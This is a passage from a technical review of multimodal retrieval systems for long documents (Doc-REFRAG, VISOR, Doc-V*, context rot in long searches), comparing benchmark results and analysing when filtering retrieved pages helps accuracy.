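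Hu and colleagues built Doc-REFRAG on the open model DocOwl2. They compared the effects of the training data and the design on three benchmarks, giving each reader 20 retrieved pages.

| Reader | DUDE | ViDoRe | MMDocIR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocOwl2 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| DocOwl2, trained on DocLongRAG | 48.4 | 51.6 | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Doc-REFRAG without DocLongRAG | 48.5 | 43.7 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
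| Doc-REFRAG with DocLongRAG | 53.2 | 57.3 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Doc-REFRAG, trained with random pages | 34.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 35.4 |

Doc-REFRAG without DocLongRAG was still trained on the two collections that supplied DocLongRAG's questions, but with only a few pages per question, so it is a rough control for the effect of training on similar questions. Adding DocLongRAG's noisy examples raised the average by 6.2 points, though nearly three quarters of that gain came from ViDoRe and almost none from MMDocIR. Adding them also increased the amount of training, and each figure comes from a single training run.

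The bottom row is harder to interpret. Training with about 37 random pages per question left the model worse than the original DocOwl2, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence for their hard negatives. But this version also skipped the step that removes unsuitable questions, so either change could have contributed to the worse result. Training on the filtered questions with random pages would be a fairer comparison.

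Training reduced the decline in accuracy but did not eliminate it. When the number of retrieved pages rose from 20 to 50, Doc-REFRAG's average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 50.2%, and DocOwl2's fell from 48.9% to 37.2%.

Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary reader, scored 46.6% with the retriever's top five pages. With all 20, which contained 93.4% of the gold pages, its reported average was 51.3%, although the six separate scores average 53.6%. When a second model re-sorted the 20 pages and kept the best five, the reader scored 53.2%. The fifteen extra pages therefore helped more than they hurt, and narrowing the 20 pages to the best five gained two points at most. For this reader, finding the evidence mattered more than removing distractors. Re-sorting also raised the total time per question from 4.2 to 15.4 seconds, while Doc-REFRAG took 6.1.

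### Reading a few pages at a time

Other systems let the model search repeatedly. In VISOR, by Shen and colleagues, the model writes a search query, receives one page and writes notes on anything that might help. It can enlarge part of the page, search again or answer. The context keeps the question and notes at the top and the last two turns in full, but drops older page images.

The model also has to learn when to stop, and its training penalizes a missing page much more than a wasted search. It loses a full point if it answers without all the gold pages and half a point if it stops as soon as it has them. It can make one more search to check without penalty, but if it makes two or more, it loses a tenth of a point for each. It would have to make six extra searches to lose more than it would by stopping immediately.

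On SlideVQA, VISOR with Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.4% of questions correctly. EVisRAG, a trained system that always fetches three slides, answered 69.1%. The two were nearly equal on single-hop questions, but VISOR led 53.6% to 42.3% on multi-hop ones. VISOR fetched only 2.34 slides on average, yet it retrieved all the needed slides for 84.2% of questions, compared with 80.2% for EVisRAG.

Dividing accuracy by coverage, as in the depth sweeps, gives a success rate of 0.86 for both systems. By this rough measure, better coverage explains all of VISOR's overall advantage, and VISOR was no better at using complete evidence. VISOR was also trained on SlideVQA questions, so some of its search skill may be specific to that collection.

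Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the trained system, which gives a rare direct comparison between keeping too much and discarding too much:

| Old page images | Notes | ViDoSeek | SlideVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Kept | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| Kept | Kept | 70.9 | 67.5 |
| Kept | None | 68.5 | 64.6 |
| Dropped | None | 47.8 | 51.3 |

Dropping old pages raised scores by four to five points with notes but lowered them by 13 to 21 points without notes. The gain is consistent with old pages distracting the model or making the input too long. The versions without notes also lacked the check on when to enlarge a page, so the notes may not explain the whole difference. Replacing the old pages with blank images would show whether their content or their length lowered the scores.

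Doc-V* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts by showing the model small numbered thumbnails of every page, which are too coarse for reading body text but good enough for finding a chart or a contents page. The model can then search in its own words for up to four new pages, request pages by number, or answer. After each step, it lists the relevant pages and writes a summary. It has at most eight steps, and the full-size pages it has opened stay in the context.

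Their best comparison gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the same number of pages from MMLongBench-Doc with and without this procedure:

| Method | Pages | All questions | One page needed | Several needed | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retrieval | 6.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 13.4 | 70.4 |
| Doc-V* | 5.6 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 23.5 | 45.7 |

Fewer pages can't explain this gain. The improvement was also larger on questions that need one page than on those that need several, so it doesn't come mainly from combining evidence. But accuracy on unanswerable questions fell by almost 25 points. The trained model attempts an answer far more often, and some of its gain on answerable questions may come from refusing less. Zheng and colleagues trained it on about 11,000 examples, but they didn't train the same reader on those questions with a fixed set of pages as a control.

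Removing the running summaries lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in an earlier version of the model, so the notes probably help here too.

Both systems achieve their gains with more model calls than a fixed pipeline, which usually needs one. VISOR's average of 2.34 slides implies at least three calls for a typical question, counting the answer, and Doc-V* can use eight. On documents averaging 107 pages, Doc-V* took more time and memory than fixed retrieval but less than reading every page. Neither comparison used a fixed pipeline with the same amount of computation, such as one that answers several times and keeps the most common answer.

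### When the search history becomes the long context

Repeated searching can recreate the original problem, because the model's own queries, results and reasoning pile up in the prompt. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, using four large open models that answered hard questions by searching text sources for up to 100 turns. As the history grew, the models more often gave up or gave wrong answers that they had marked as uncertain. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 gave up on 38.6% of questions. MiniMax-M2.5 gave up on 5.2%, but 48.2% of its answers were wrong and marked as uncertain.

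Difficult questions also take longer to search, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a long history causes failure. Xia and colleagues therefore deleted parts of the history, always keeping the latest three turns. When they deleted the model's earlier reasoning, Qwen3.5-397B searched for longer and its histories on BrowseComp grew from 57,800 to 71,700 tokens on average. Yet giving up and uncertain wrong answers became less common across the tests overall. Where histories grew, a reduction in length can't explain the improvement. The models may do worse when they can reread their own failed attempts, which in effect are distractors.

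Deleting everything except the latest turns almost eliminated both kinds of failure, but many searches then never finished. The test's design partly explains this result, because a model has little basis for giving up once its failed searches are deleted. The model also loses the evidence it has found, as VISOR did when it dropped pages without keeping notes.

Of seven ways to manage the history, summarising it and discarding old search results together gave the best balance of cost and reliability. VISOR's notes and two-turn window work in much the same way. Running each search several times and filtering out the runs in which the model gave up or expressed doubt raised accuracy by 2.6% to 4.9% on average. That gain comes from extra computation, because each search still has the same growing history.

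### How often a filter can be wrong

All these systems risk discarding something the reader needs. Let d be the accuracy lost to distractors, m the accuracy lost when the needed item is missing, and x the share of questions for which the filter discards it. A filter that removes all the distractors then raises accuracy only if

$$x < \frac{d}{m}$$

The 50-photograph test is roughly consistent with this. Accuracy was 22 points lower when the model answered from all the photographs than when it answered from only the right one. It was about 30 points lower when the right one was missed, judging by the attention method, which almost always missed it and scored 51.2%. A selector should therefore help if it picks the wrong photograph less than about three quarters of the time. ReToken was wrong 35% of the time and helped a lot. SigLIP2, a separate similarity model, was wrong 79% of the time and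 made little difference, scoring 60.7%. The attention method made the answers worse.

Filters have less room for error when the model reads document pages. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, eighteen extra pages lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 11 points. If the model would still answer 15% of questions correctly without the evidence, losing the evidence page lowers its score by about 39 points. Even a filter that removes every extra page would then stop helping once it also lost the evidence for 28% of questions. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra in VELD-QA, one or two extra pages lowered scores by 2 to 4 points, while missing evidence lowered them by 35 to 39. With so few distractors to remove, a filter for these models could lose a gold page on only about 5 to 12% of questions before it did more harm than good.
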